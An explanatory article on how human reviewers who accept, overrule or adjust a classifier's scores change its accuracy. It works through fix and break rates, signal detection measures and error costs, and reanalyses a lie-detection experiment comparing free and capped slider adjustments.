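# Overruling and adjusting a classifier's output: how human review changes accuracy

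## How a classifier's score reaches a human reviewer

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into classes, such as emails into spam and ordinary mail, X-rays into suspicious and clear, or statements into lies and truths. In many organisations, a person reviews the program's output and may accept or change it before anyone acts on it. Radiologists, luggage screeners, content moderators and judges all do this. Psychologists have compared reviewed decisions with the program's own since the 1960s, and have often found the reviewed ones less accurate.

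A text classifier might give a short written statement about someone's plans for the coming week a score of 62 out of 100 for being a lie. A reviewer sees the statement and the score, and must decide whether to believe the writer. Kleinberg and Verschuere (2020) gave people this task in *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance*. Their classifier counted words in 93 categories and passed the counts to a random forest, a large collection of decision trees that each learn from a random part of the training statements. The trees' votes yield an estimated probability that the statement is a lie, which the reviewers saw as the starting position of a slider.

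### Scores, thresholds and measures of accuracy

A classifier gives each case a score, usually an estimated probability that the case belongs to a class. For example, if a classifier that detects lies is well calibrated, about 62 of every 100 statements it scores at 62% are lies. Many classifiers are badly calibrated, so their scores look more exact than they are.

The threshold is the score at which the decision switches from one label to the other. A common choice is 50%, according to *G4 & the balanced metric family*, an article on testing medical devices. The statement that scored 62 gets the label "lie" with a threshold of 50, but "truthful" with a threshold of 65.

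Ten hypothetical statements can illustrate the usual measures. The five lies score 88, 74, 62, 55 and 41, and the five truths score 67, 58, 36, 29 and 15. The threshold is 50.

- *Accuracy* is the share of all cases with the correct label. Four lies and three truths fall on the right side of 50, so accuracy is 7 out of 10, or 70%.
- The *true positive rate* is the share of lies that the classifier labels as lies: 4 out of 5, or 80%.
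- The *true negative rate* is the share of truths that it labels as truthful: 3 out of 5, or 60%.

Medical writers call the last two sensitivity and specificity, as does *ROC Analysis* (Flach, 2016). Moving the threshold trades one for the other. With the threshold at 60, the classifier misses the lie that scored 55 and clears the truth that scored 58, so the true positive rate drops to 60%, the true negative rate rises to 80%, and accuracy stays at 70%.

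Accuracy also depends on how common lies are. If a share *p* of the statements are lies, then

accuracy = *p* × true positive rate + (1 − *p*) × true negative rate.

At an airport, perhaps 5 statements in 100 are lies. A classifier that correctly identifies 80% of lies and 60% of truthful statements would then be 61% accurate, while a rule that labelled every statement truthful would be 95% accurate but detect no lies. This is why studies of lie detection report both rates alongside accuracy.

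The remaining measure, AUC, does not require choosing a threshold. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the true positive rate against the share of truths wrongly labelled as lies at every possible threshold. Google's teaching material explains AUC as the probability that a randomly chosen positive case, here a lie, scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The ten statements form 25 pairs of one lie and one truth, and the lie scores higher in 20 of them, so the AUC is 0.80. An AUC of 0.50 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means a perfect ranking.

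A reviewer can lower accuracy without changing AUC. Suppose a trusting reviewer lowers all ten scores by 15 points, which has the same effect as raising the threshold to 65. AUC stays at 0.80 because the ranking is the same. But the lies that scored 62 and 55 drop below the threshold, only one truth drops with them, and accuracy falls from 70% to 60%.

### What the reviewer may do with the score

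*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) classifies human oversight by how closely a person is involved in individual cases. A person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop watches and steps in on exceptions, and a person over the loop sets objectives and checks overall results. Even among reviewers who work closely on individual cases, authority varies widely. The table applies five versions of that authority to the statement that scored 62, with the threshold at 50.

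| Authority | What the reviewer may do | Can "lie" become "truthful"? |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject the label | Keep "lie" or replace it | Yes |
| Move the score freely | Choose any value from 0 to 100 | Yes |
| Move the score by at most 10 points | Choose any value from 52 to 72 | No |
| Change a set number of cases | Choose any value, while changes remain | Yes, at the price of one change |
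| See only cases that score 40 to 60 | Nothing, because the case never arrives | No |

In the simplest arrangement, the reviewer either accepts or rejects the machine's label. Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2024) write this decision as a function of the case, the label and any extra expertise the reviewer has, in *AI, Meet Human*, a survey of systems that combine people with machine learning. In other arrangements, the reviewer can adjust the machine's score. Kleinberg and Verschuere let one group of reviewers move the score freely and capped the change at 10 points for another.

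Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested two limits on how far people could change a statistical model's forecasts of high school students' percentile ranks on a maths test. Some participants could shift all 20 forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, and others could replace 10 of the 20 outright. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, treat the second kind of limit as a budgeting problem, in which a caseworker with a fixed number of overrides must decide whether to use one on the current household or save it for a stronger case that might come later.

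Content moderation systems commonly send human moderators only the uncertain cases, those with scores near the threshold. The classifier handles the rest automatically, which spares moderators most of the volume but means that nobody reviews its high-confidence mistakes.

The instructions in the slider experiment asked people to "adjust" the machine's judgement even when they could drag it from one end to the other, which in practice is overruling. Accuracy depends only on which side of the threshold the final score lands, so moving a score from 62 to 49 changes the label just as moving it to 5 does. Adjusting and overruling lie on one scale, set by the cap on how far the reviewer can move the score. A cap of 0 allows no change, and a cap of 100 gives the reviewer full power to overrule. In between, a flip (a change that carries a case across the threshold) is possible only if the score lies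 within the cap's distance of the threshold. The other two arrangements fit the same scale case by case. Selective review amounts to a cap of 100 inside the uncertain band and 0 outside it, and a budget to a cap of 100 until the changes run out.

A 10-point cap on adjustments lets the reviewer change only three of the ten labels, those of the statements that scored 58, 55 and 41. Two of those three labels are wrong, and the classifier made only three mistakes in total. Without the cap, the reviewer could change any label, including all seven correct ones. Real errors may not cluster near the threshold, but where they do, a cap protects more correct labels than incorrect ones.

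None of this applies neatly to forecasts without a threshold. When the output is a percentile or a sales figure, error is the distance between the forecast and the actual value, so every small adjustment makes the result a little better or worse.

### Why organisations keep a person in the process

The reason for human review that bears directly on accuracy is private information, which the reviewer has and the classifier lacks. Kleinberg and Verschuere give the example of a traveller who writes about taking the London tube from Stansted Airport. A reader who knows that the tube does not go to Stansted becomes suspicious, but a program that counts words cannot detect the error. A present-day language model would probably catch it, but would still lack information from outside the text, such as a moderator's knowledge of a quarrel that began on another platform, or what a doctor noticed while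 examining the patient.

Someone has to answer for the decision, and in some fields the law requires a person who can override the machine. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that responsibility should trace back to a human who understood the system and could influence it, which rules out a manager with neither understanding nor influence. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, an article for general readers, suggests that reviewers who carry the responsibility feel a strong need to contribute something, even where approving every output would be statistically better.

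Many people also refuse to use an algorithm if they cannot adjust its output. In the maths-test experiment, only 32% of participants chose the model's forecasts over their own when they had to take them unchanged. When they could shift each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose the model. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, found a smaller effect when they offered 292 participants a choice between an algorithm's recommendations and equally accurate ones from another person. Participants already picked the algorithm in 66% of choices, and the option to adjust its recommendations added 7 percentage points. Their adjustments made the final predictions less accurate.

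Responsibility and acceptance can justify keeping a human reviewer even where review makes decisions less accurate, but the organisation ought to know how many errors this adds. The only reason to expect review to improve accuracy is that the reviewer has information the classifier lacks.

### The broken leg

The classic argument for making exceptions to a formula comes from the American psychologist Paul Meehl. His 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* compared "clinical" prediction, in which an expert combines the facts in their head, with "statistical" prediction, in which a formula combines them. Meehl imagined a sociologist whose equation gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. The sociologist then learns that the professor has just broken a leg. The equation has no term for broken legs because they are so rare, but this one fact is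 enough to reject the 90% estimate.

Bayes' rule shows how strong a new fact must be to justify overruling the score, if the score is well calibrated and the fact is independent of what the formula has already used. When the formula gives a 90% chance that someone will go out, the odds are 9 to 1, so the fact must be more than nine times as likely among people who stay at home as among people who go out. A broken leg is easily strong enough. For the statement that scored 62, the odds are only about 1.6 to 1, so a much weaker clue would justify a flip, though a reviewer's hunch that the writer "sounds sincere" may still be too weak.

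In *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment*, a 1989 article in *Science*, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl returned to the example. They accepted that real exceptions exist, but warned that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find exceptions too often, so their wrong departures outnumber the right ones.

In *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993) describe an experiment in which people picked winners of a baseball award. The experimenters told them, correctly, that the candidate whose team finished higher had won 70% of the time. Following this rule every time would have given 14 correct answers. Participants averaged fewer, and those who knew baseball did worse than those who did not, apparently because they used the rule less often. Experts who received a simple rule for telling neurosis from psychosis in personality-test profiles also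 did worse than the rule. Dawes, Faust and Meehl acknowledge that researchers had tried this arrangement, in which people can override a rule, in only a few settings.

People see too many exceptions partly because a strength that seems special in one case can be common among the others. The psychology department at the University of Oregon had decided to screen graduate applicants by grades and test scores. Dawes secretly passed on to the admissions committee some applicants who had failed the screen but showed a particular strength elsewhere. The committee rated none of them high enough to have a chance. Their strengths were real, but for every such applicant there was another who had passed the screen and had a comparable strength.

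Many of these studies gave the expert and the formula the same facts, so the expert had no extra information, like the broken leg in Meehl's example, that could justify overruling the formula. When the expert knows more, the result can change. Dawes and colleagues cite an intensive-care study in which a doctor who had examined the patients predicted better than APACHE-II, a scoring system based on recorded measurements. They add that a formula with the same extra facts might have done as well, and that the system's next version, APACHE-III, did beat doctors at predicting survival to discharge. They advised adding the clinician's observations to the model as new variables and using data to determine their predictive value. That works for observations that recur but does little for truly rare facts, where Meehl's original argument still holds.

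### The machine alone as the comparison

Suppose that unaided reviewers label 60% of statements correctly, the classifier 70%, and reviewers who see the classifier's scores 66%. Seeing the scores makes reviewers 6 points more accurate, but they are still 4 points less accurate than the classifier alone. An organisation that already runs the classifier could accept every output, so for that organisation review lowers accuracy by 4 points. A study that compares assisted reviewers only with unaided ones would miss this loss and report a success.

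People working with an algorithm commonly do better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two performs better alone. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, summarises an experiment by Green and Chen in which people who saw an algorithm's recommendations predicted better than people who did not, but still did significantly worse than the algorithm. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports a similar result from a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. Human and machine together beat the human alone by 0.64 and fell short of the better of the two by 0.23, measured in Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

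A good reviewer could in principle improve on the accuracy of a classifier working alone. Researchers call it complementarity when the two together make fewer errors than either would separately. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) measured how much complementarity was possible on 3,957 items from safety-related tasks. The AI was right on 65.3% of them. Committees of unassisted people were right on a further 12.7% where the AI was wrong, so always choosing the correct answer when the two disagreed would have raised accuracy to 78.0%. The methods the researchers tried did not consistently achieve that gain.

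A fair comparison requires the machine's original output for every case, stored before the reviewer changes it, and the true outcome, which can be harder to obtain. A parole board learns who reoffends only among the people it releases, and a nurse who correctly expects violence on a ward may prevent it and so appear wrong. Critics have used such cases to defend expert judgement. Dawes and colleagues reply that this defence needs a new explanation for every field in which the formula outperforms experts, and that the defence's supporters had offered no data for these explanations.

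## When changing an output raises or lowers accuracy

Human review makes a classifier's output more accurate only if the reviewer corrects more wrong labels than they introduce. Even a reviewer with good judgement can introduce more errors than they correct.

### Counting fixes and breaks

Take a task with two labels, such as "lie" and "truthful". Let *a* be the accuracy of the machine alone. The fix rate *f* is the share of the machine's wrong labels that the reviewer corrects, and the break rate *b* is the share of its correct labels that the reviewer spoils. The machine gets a share *a* of the cases right, and the reviewer spoils *ab* of them. It gets 1 − *a* wrong, and the reviewer corrects (1 − *a*)*f*. So

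combined accuracy = *a* − *ab* + (1 − *a*)*f*.

Review raises accuracy only if (1 − *a*)*f* is larger than *ab*, which rearranges to

*f* / *b* > *a* / (1 − *a*).

Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 cases correctly, so *a* = 0.90. A reviewer corrects 20% of its errors and spoils 5% of its correct labels. The reviewer has some skill, being four times as likely to overrule a wrong label as a right one. But the reviewer corrects only 20 of the 100 errors and spoils 45 of the 900 correct labels, so accuracy falls from 90% to 87.5%. To break even, the reviewer would have to be nine times as likely to overrule a wrong label as a right one.

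The inequality is Bayes' rule, as in the broken leg case. The odds that the machine's label is right are *a* / (1 − *a*), and *f* / *b* measures how strongly the reviewer's objection counts against it. With only two labels, more than half of the reviewer's flips must be right for accuracy to rise. In the example, 20 of the 65 flips (31%) are right.

The same arithmetic applies when the reviewer is another program. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, studied language models answering 150 competition mathematics questions. Each model's starting answer was the one it gave most often in 16 attempts, and further computation could then replace it. They write the change in accuracy as

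share of cases overridden × (share of overrides that fix − share of overrides that break).

For the reviewer above, the change in accuracy is 6.5% × (31% − 69%), a loss of 2.5 percentage points. In a task with many possible answers, some overrides replace one wrong answer with another and leave accuracy unchanged, so a method can raise accuracy even if fewer than half of its overrides are right.

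### Why a better machine needs a more selective reviewer

The table applies the same reviewer, with a fix rate of 20% and a break rate of 5%, to three classifiers.

| Machine alone | *f* / *b* needed to break even | Fixes per 1,000 cases | Breaks per 1,000 cases | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | about 2.2 | 62 | 34.5 | 71.75% |
| 90% | 9 | 20 | 45 | 87.5% |
| 99% | 99 | 2 | 49.5 | 94.25% |

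The reviewer raises the accuracy of the weakest classifier and lowers that of the other two, because a more accurate classifier leaves fewer errors to correct and more correct labels to spoil. At 99% accuracy, a classifier makes ten errors in 1,000 cases. A reviewer who corrected all ten but also spoiled 1% of the 990 correct labels would introduce about ten new errors, so accuracy would barely improve.

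A reviewer can become more selective by overruling only when the evidence is very strong, but will usually miss some errors as a result. In one of Ma and Zhang's methods, the model wrote eight programs to solve each question, and the programs' answer replaced the original if enough of them agreed. When five had to agree, the method made 2.81 fixes and 0.67 breaks per 100 cases. Requiring six eliminated the breaks and reduced fixes only slightly, to 2.59. Stricter agreement lost many more fixes when a more accurate model supplied the eight extra answers. Fixes then fell from 9.04 per 100 cases when five answers had to agree to 0.52 when all eight did.

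A reviewer who cannot tell the machine's right answers from its wrong ones overrules both at the same rate, so *f* / *b* is 1. If the machine is right more than half the time, that ratio is too low for overruling to raise accuracy. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) show that if a reviewer overrules 30% of a 70% accurate machine's outputs at random, expected accuracy drops to 58%.

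They also derive a limit on how often a reviewer can overrule a machine without lowering accuracy. A 90% accurate machine makes 10 errors in 100 cases. If the reviewer overrules more than 20 of its outputs, more than half of those changes must be wrong, even if they include all 10 errors. In general, accuracy must fall once the share of overruled outputs exceeds 2(1 − *a*), where *a* is the machine's accuracy. For a 70% accurate machine, the limit is 60%. An organisation that knows its classifier's accuracy can check whether reviewers exceed the limit by counting overrides, without finding out which ones were right. Staying below the limit doesn't guarantee that accuracy is maintained, since a reviewer who makes only a few changes may get them all wrong.

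People often fall short of the required ratio. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets in which people made decisions with an AI's advice, on tasks ranging from identifying skin cancer to spotting fake videos. The AI was right 77% of the time, so people needed a ratio of about 3.3 to match its accuracy. In 21% of cases, the AI was right and the person initially disagreed, and people switched to the AI's answer in only 34% of these. In another 13%, the AI was wrong and the person disagreed, and people kept their own, correct answer in 80% of these. These averages imply about 10 fixes and 14 breaks per 100 cases, assuming people never changed their minds when they already agreed with the AI. The fix rate is then about 45% and the break rate about 18%, a ratio of 2.5. This calculation is rough because the datasets differed, and in some of them people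 with advice did better than the AI alone.

Staying alert also becomes harder as errors become rarer. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, an article in the business school magazine Knowledge at Wharton, reports research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon. Bastani and Cachon find that the pay needed to keep people checking carefully rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable, because almost everything they check is correct.

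### Changes to a score, with and without a cap

When the reviewer changes a score, the formula still applies, but a change counts as a fix or a break only if it flips the classification. If the threshold is *t* and the reviewer can move a score by at most *c*, flips are possible only for scores between *t* − *c* and *t* + *c*, so any gain or loss in accuracy must come from cases in that range.

Let *m* be the share of all cases that fall in this band, and *q* the machine's accuracy on them. The worst possible reviewer flips every correct label in the band and leaves the wrong ones alone, which lowers accuracy by *mq*. A perfect reviewer flips only the wrong labels and raises it by *m*(1 − *q*). So

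−*mq* ≤ change in accuracy ≤ *m*(1 − *q*).

Without a cap, the worst possible loss is *a* and the best possible gain is 1 − *a*.

The classifier described earlier labels 900 of 1,000 cases correctly. Suppose a reviewer can change each score by at most 20 points, and 200 cases score between 30 and 70. The classifier labels 120 of these correctly. With this cap, review can lower accuracy by at most 12 percentage points and raise it by at most 8. The reviewer can't change the other 800 labels, of which 780 are correct and 20 are wrong.

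Inside the band, the machine's accuracy is 60%, so the break-even ratio is 1.5 instead of 9. The reviewer who fixes 20% of errors and breaks 5% of correct labels now fixes 16 labels and breaks 6. Overall accuracy rises to 91%, whereas without the cap it fell to 87.5%.

This assumes that the reviewer spots errors as well among borderline cases as elsewhere. Cases that are hard for the machine may also be hard for people, which would lower the ratio inside the band. In this example, the ratio could fall from 4 to 1.5 before review stopped helping.

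The cap works best when the machine's errors have scores near the threshold, as they tend to when scores are well calibrated. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) shows that a perfect reviewer's expected gain on a case with probability *p* is the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. Such a reviewer prevents an error in half of the cases that score 50%, but in only one in a hundred of those that score 99%. The break-even ratio rises from 1 at a score of 50% to 99 at a score of 99%.

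An overconfident classifier makes many of its errors far from the threshold, where a cap on the size of adjustments prevents reviewers from correcting them. So a classifier's accuracy alone does not determine how well it will work with a reviewer. In the model in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), people who see an AI's answer and its confidence can make better decisions with a less accurate AI if its confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

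### Shifting the threshold or adding noise

Two reviewers can reduce accuracy by the same amount for different reasons. One might be too trusting and lower every score, while the other raises some scores and lowers others at random. Signal detection theory provides a way to distinguish the first reviewer's consistent bias from the second's random error.

In the theory's simplest version, each statement produces some amount of evidence that it is a lie. This amount follows one normal (bell-shaped) curve for truths and another for lies. The curves have the same width, but the one for lies is centred on a higher value. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines sensitivity, written *d′*, as the distance between the two centres in standard deviations. The criterion is the amount of evidence at which the decision switches to "lie", so it works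 like the threshold.

Both are calculated from the hit rate *H*, which is the true positive rate, and the false alarm rate *F*, which is the share of truths that end up labeled "lie".

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* turns a share into a position on the normal curve, so *z*(0.50) is 0, *z*(0.84) is about 1 and *z*(0.16) is about −1. A criterion of 0 lies midway between the two curves. A positive criterion means it takes more evidence to call a statement a lie.

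Two hypothetical reviewers adjust the same classifier's output for a set of statements, half of which are lies. The trusting reviewer lowers the evidence of lying for every statement by half a standard deviation. The erratic reviewer adds a random positive or negative amount to each, with a standard deviation of about 0.55.

| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | *d′* | Criterion | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
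| Machine alone | 80% | 20% | 1.7 | 0 | 80% |
| Trusting reviewer | 63% | 9% | 1.7 | 0.5 | 77% |
| Erratic reviewer | 77% | 23% | 1.5 | 0 | 77% |

Both reviewers lower accuracy by 3 points, but only the trusting reviewer's loss is easy to reverse. Lowering the threshold by the same half a standard deviation restores the original 80%. The erratic reviewer changes the order of the statements, which no threshold can undo. AUC therefore falls from 0.88 to 0.85 for the erratic reviewer but stays the same for the trusting one. Averaging the changes of several erratic reviewers would cancel out some of the noise, but averaging those of several equally trusting reviewers would not reduce the shift.

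A shift can also raise accuracy. If only 5% of the statements are lies, as at the hypothetical airport, the machine alone is still 80% accurate, but the trusting reviewer raises accuracy to about 90%, because truths are so common there that avoiding false alarms affects accuracy more than catching lies does. The erratic reviewer still lowers accuracy to 77%.

The same formulas can measure how well a reviewer detects the machine's errors. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats oversight as signal detection, where the signal is an inaccurate or unfair output. The fix rate is then the hit rate, and the break rate is the false alarm rate. The reviewer with a fix rate of 20% and a break rate of 5% has a *d′* of 0.8 and a criterion of 1.2, so this person has some ability to spot errors and is already reluctant to overrule.

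That reviewer should be far more reluctant to overrule a 90% accurate machine. If *d′* stays at 0.8, accuracy is highest with a criterion of about 2.7. The reviewer would then make about one fix and slightly less than one break per 1,000 cases, which would barely raise accuracy. To fix half of the machine's errors and break even, a reviewer needs a *d′* of about 0.8 with a 69% accurate machine, 1.6 with a 90% accurate one and 2.6 with a 99% accurate one.

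Berger and colleagues use the two measures to study why people make poor use of AI advice. They find that people discriminate poorly between good and bad advice and also accept too little of it. Which problem matters more varies by task. In a dataset of genuine and fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%. People could have improved a lot on this task by accepting the AI's answers more often, without getting better at spotting its mistakes. In judging the sentiment of book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. Their willingness to accept advice was already close to neutral, so they could have improved substantially only by getting better at telling good advice from bad.

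### When one kind of error costs more

So far, every error has counted the same. But missing a cancer is usually much worse than sending a healthy person for another test, so a reviewer who makes more errors in total may still be doing the right thing.

Suppose a classifier screens 1,000 scans, of which 100 show cancer. It misses 40 of the cancers and raises 60 false alarms, so its accuracy is 90%. A reviewer then changes 65 scans from "clear" to "suspicious", but only 20 of them show cancer. This corrects 20 errors and adds 45, so accuracy falls to 87.5%.

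If a missed cancer counts as 10 units of harm and a false alarm as 1, the machine's 40 missed cancers and 60 false alarms add up to 40 × 10 + 60 × 1 = 460 units. After review, 20 missed cancers and 105 false alarms add up to 305. The reviewer's changes prevent 20 missed cancers and add 45 false alarms, so they reduce total harm if a missed cancer is more than 45 / 20 = 2.25 times as harmful as a false alarm.

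A reviewer who correctly clears 45 of the false alarms but also clears 20 real cancers raises accuracy to 92.5% and the cost to 615 units.

These costs also determine where the threshold should be. If a scan has probability *p* of showing cancer, calling it clear has an expected cost of 10*p*, and calling it suspicious has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. The two are equal when *p* is 1/11, so any scan with a probability above about 9% should count as suspicious. In general,

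best threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) uses a threshold of this form for an algorithm that decides whom to hire. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which gives the highest accuracy when scores are well calibrated.

A person's criterion for deciding that something is wrong should depend on the consequences of each kind of error. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) adds that it should also depend on the machine's output. A person should need less evidence to conclude that something is wrong after an alert than when there is no alert.

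If the cancer classifier used a threshold of 50%, part of the reviewer's benefit may come simply from calling more scans suspicious. Lowering the threshold to 9% might have found the same cancers without a reviewer. To learn whether the reviewer adds anything more, the hospital would have to compare the harm from errors in the reviewed decisions with the harm from the classifier's errors when it works alone at the 9% threshold.

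## The lie-detection experiment that compared overruling with adjusting

Kleinberg and Verschuere's slider experiment compared free overruling of a lie-detection classifier with capped adjusting. The machine alone was right 69% of the time. Free overruling reduced accuracy to chance, and capped adjusting did not improve on the machine. The abstract of the journal version, *How humans impair automated deception detection performance* (2021), gives the same main results as the 2020 preprint. They also published the counts needed to calculate fix and break rates, and the numbers below come from the preprint.

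### Statements about the coming week

The 2,027 participants, who were paid and recruited through the website Prolific, wrote about their most important non-work activity of the next seven days. Truthful writers described a real plan. Each liar saw three activities that truthful writers had named, said which did not apply to them, and had to pretend that one of those was their own plan. Because lies and truths covered the same activities, a classifier could not identify liars by topic alone.

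*Verbal lie detection using Large Language Models* (Loconte, Russo and colleagues, 2023) reprints a pair of these statements about taking a daughter swimming, and both sound plausible. The truthful writer goes to a weekly class where a 16-month-old is learning to blow bubbles. The liar describes a plan to take an eight-year-old early on Saturday, when the pool is quieter, to practise in the deep end before she starts a new school.

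Kleinberg and Verschuere asked writers to describe the activity as specifically as possible, and then to say what information would reassure a reader that they were telling the truth. The researchers dropped 387 writers, mostly because their answers were too short. That left 1,640 statements, of which 857 were lies.

They trained two random forests on 1,313 statements and tested them on the other 327. The first used word categories and labelled 69% of the test statements correctly. The second used only the frequencies of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech, and labelled 64% correctly. The reviewers saw scores from the first. Choosing the better of two models by their test results slightly overstates its accuracy, but 69% is ordinary for this field. In *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026) found an average accuracy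 of 74.4% for sets with equal numbers of lies and truths, and little sign that newer kinds of model do better.

### Three sliders

In an earlier study by C. G. Harris, people saw a classifier's labels for hotel reviews and judged whether each review was fake or genuine. They were right 95.1% of the time, but the classifier alone was right 94.9% of the time, which left little room for improvement. The participants also couldn't see the classifier's confidence in each label. Kleinberg and Verschuere chose a harder task and showed participants the classifier's score.

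Their 586 judges each read five statements and rated them on a slider from 0 (certainly truthful) to 100 (certainly deceptive). The judges worked under one of three conditions:

- *Unaided* (207 judges). The slider started at 50, and the judges saw no machine score.
- *Free slider* (177 judges). The slider started at the machine's score, and the judges could drag it anywhere.
- *Capped slider* (202 judges). The slider started at the machine's score, and the judges could move it by up to 10 points either way, within a green band.

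Judges in the second and third conditions learned that the starting point was the judgement of an artificial intelligence program, but not how often the program was right. They earned a fixed £1.25 plus 25 pence for each correct judgement.

About three judges in each condition rated each of 325 test statements, and Kleinberg and Verschuere averaged the ratings for each statement. An average above 52 counted as "lie". They chose 52 to match the accuracy of guessing, since about 52% of the statements were lies. The machine's threshold was 50.

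### Accuracy in each condition

| | Accuracy (95% interval) | AUC | True positive rate | True negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 69% (63–74) | 0.75 | 76% | 60% |
| Unaided judges | 50% (45–56) | 0.52 | 24% | 78% |
| Free slider | 51% (45–58) | 0.49 | 25% | 76% |
| Capped slider | 67% (62–72) | 0.74 | 60% | 74% |

With the free slider, judges cleared more of the truthful writers than the machine did, but they caught only a quarter of the liars. Their results were almost identical to those of judges who had never seen a score. Their ratings had an AUC of 0.49, which means they now ranked lies above truths no better than chance, so a different threshold would not have helped.

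The 51% accuracy in the free-slider row is probably a mistake for 49%, though both figures are at chance level. The counts in the next table show 152 correct labels out of 310, which is 49%. The true positive and true negative rates also give 49% if 52% of the statements are lies.

### How many labels the judges fixed and broke

The preprint sorts the statements by whether the machine was right and whether the judges' average rating was right. The unaided judges had no machine label to change, so their row shows the number of cases in which their own label differed from the machine's.

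| | Correct labels broken | Wrong labels fixed | *f* / *b* | *f* / *b* needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided judges | 116 of 223 (52%) | 55 of 100 (55%) | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Free slider | 114 of 215 (53%) | 51 of 95 (54%) | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| Capped slider | 28 of 221 (13%) | 23 of 100 (23%) | 1.8 | 2.2 |

The totals differ because some statements are missing from each condition. The free-slider condition is missing 15, probably because it had the fewest judges and some statements received no rating. The preprint swaps two percentages in its capped condition, printing 7.17% beside the 28 broken labels and 8.72% beside the 23 fixed ones. The counts add up.

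Judges with the free slider flipped 53% of the machine's correct labels and 54% of its wrong ones. Their accuracy was 49%, the same as the expected accuracy from flipping 53% of the labels at random. Their override rate was still below the 61% limit that Schoeffer and colleagues derived for a machine of this accuracy, so counting overrides would not have revealed that the judges did no better than random flipping.

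Free overruling produced a net loss of 63 correct labels, or 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 12 to 28 points. This loss is far too large to be explained by sampling error.

Judges with the capped slider were nearly twice as likely to flip a wrong label as a correct one. But the machine was right more than twice as often as it was wrong, so there were more correct labels to flip. The judges flipped 23 wrong labels and 28 correct ones, which lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. This difference could easily be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 3. Capped review may slightly reduce accuracy, slightly improve it or have no effect.

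Much of the capped judges' apparent selectivity came from the cap. It allowed flips almost only for scores between 40 and 60, where the machine made about two thirds of its errors. Of the 180 statements in that range, the machine labelled about 112 correctly and 68 wrongly. If all 51 flips fell in the range, judges corrected 34% of the wrong labels there and made 25% of the correct ones wrong, a ratio of about 1.35. Flipping 51 of the 180 labels at random would have corrected about 19 and made about 32 wrong. The judges corrected about four more than that, and a gap of this size would arise by chance about one time in five.

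Even with adjustments capped at 10 points, perfect judges could have corrected all 68 errors in the range and raised accuracy from 69% to about 90%. The worst possible judges could have lowered it to about 35%.

### Did judges with the free slider use the score at all?

Unaided judges agreed with the machine's label on 47.1% of statements. Judges who saw the machine's score and could adjust it freely agreed on 46.8%. Chance agreement would be about 45% or 46%, given how often the machine and these judges called a statement a lie.

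The distances that judges moved the slider point the same way. Kleinberg and Verschuere report the average move towards "truthful":

| | On truthful statements | On lies |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided judges | 12.9 points | 11.2 points |
| Free slider | 11.0 points | 20.8 points |
| Capped slider | 1.7 points | 1.5 points |

Kleinberg and Verschuere attribute the pattern to truth bias, the tendency to assume that others are telling the truth. They note that with the free slider this bias was almost twice as strong for lies as for truths, while unaided judges showed no such difference.

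But the difference could arise even if the judges treated lies and truths alike, because the classifier gave lies higher starting scores. Unaided judges started at 50 and finished, on average, at about 37 for truthful statements and 39 for lies. If judges with the free slider ignored the starting point and finished in the same places, their moves of 11 and 21 points would imply average starting scores of about 48 for truths and 60 for lies. Those are plausible averages for a classifier that correctly identifies 60% of truths and 76% of lies with a threshold of 50.

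On this reading, judges who could move the slider freely were in effect making unaided judgements from a different starting position. They leaned towards "truthful" in both conditions, and seeing a score that ranked the statements fairly well did not change their final ratings. The averages cannot prove this, since some judges may have followed the machine while others moved their ratings far from its score. The published ratings could be used to test directly whether statements with higher machine scores also received higher final ratings.

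### Lost sensitivity and a shifted criterion

The true positive and true negative rates give a sensitivity (*d′*) and a criterion for each condition. As before, a positive criterion indicates a bias towards believing the writer.

| | *d′* | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 0.96 | −0.23 |
| Unaided judges | 0.07 | 0.74 |
| Free slider | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Capped slider | 0.90 | 0.20 |

Free overruling shifted the criterion strongly towards belief and also wiped out sensitivity.

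The capped slider barely changed sensitivity. It mainly moved the criterion from slightly favoring "lie" judgments to slightly favoring "truth" judgments. Accuracy hardly changed because these two positions were about equally far from the midpoint and the statements were almost evenly split between lies and truths.

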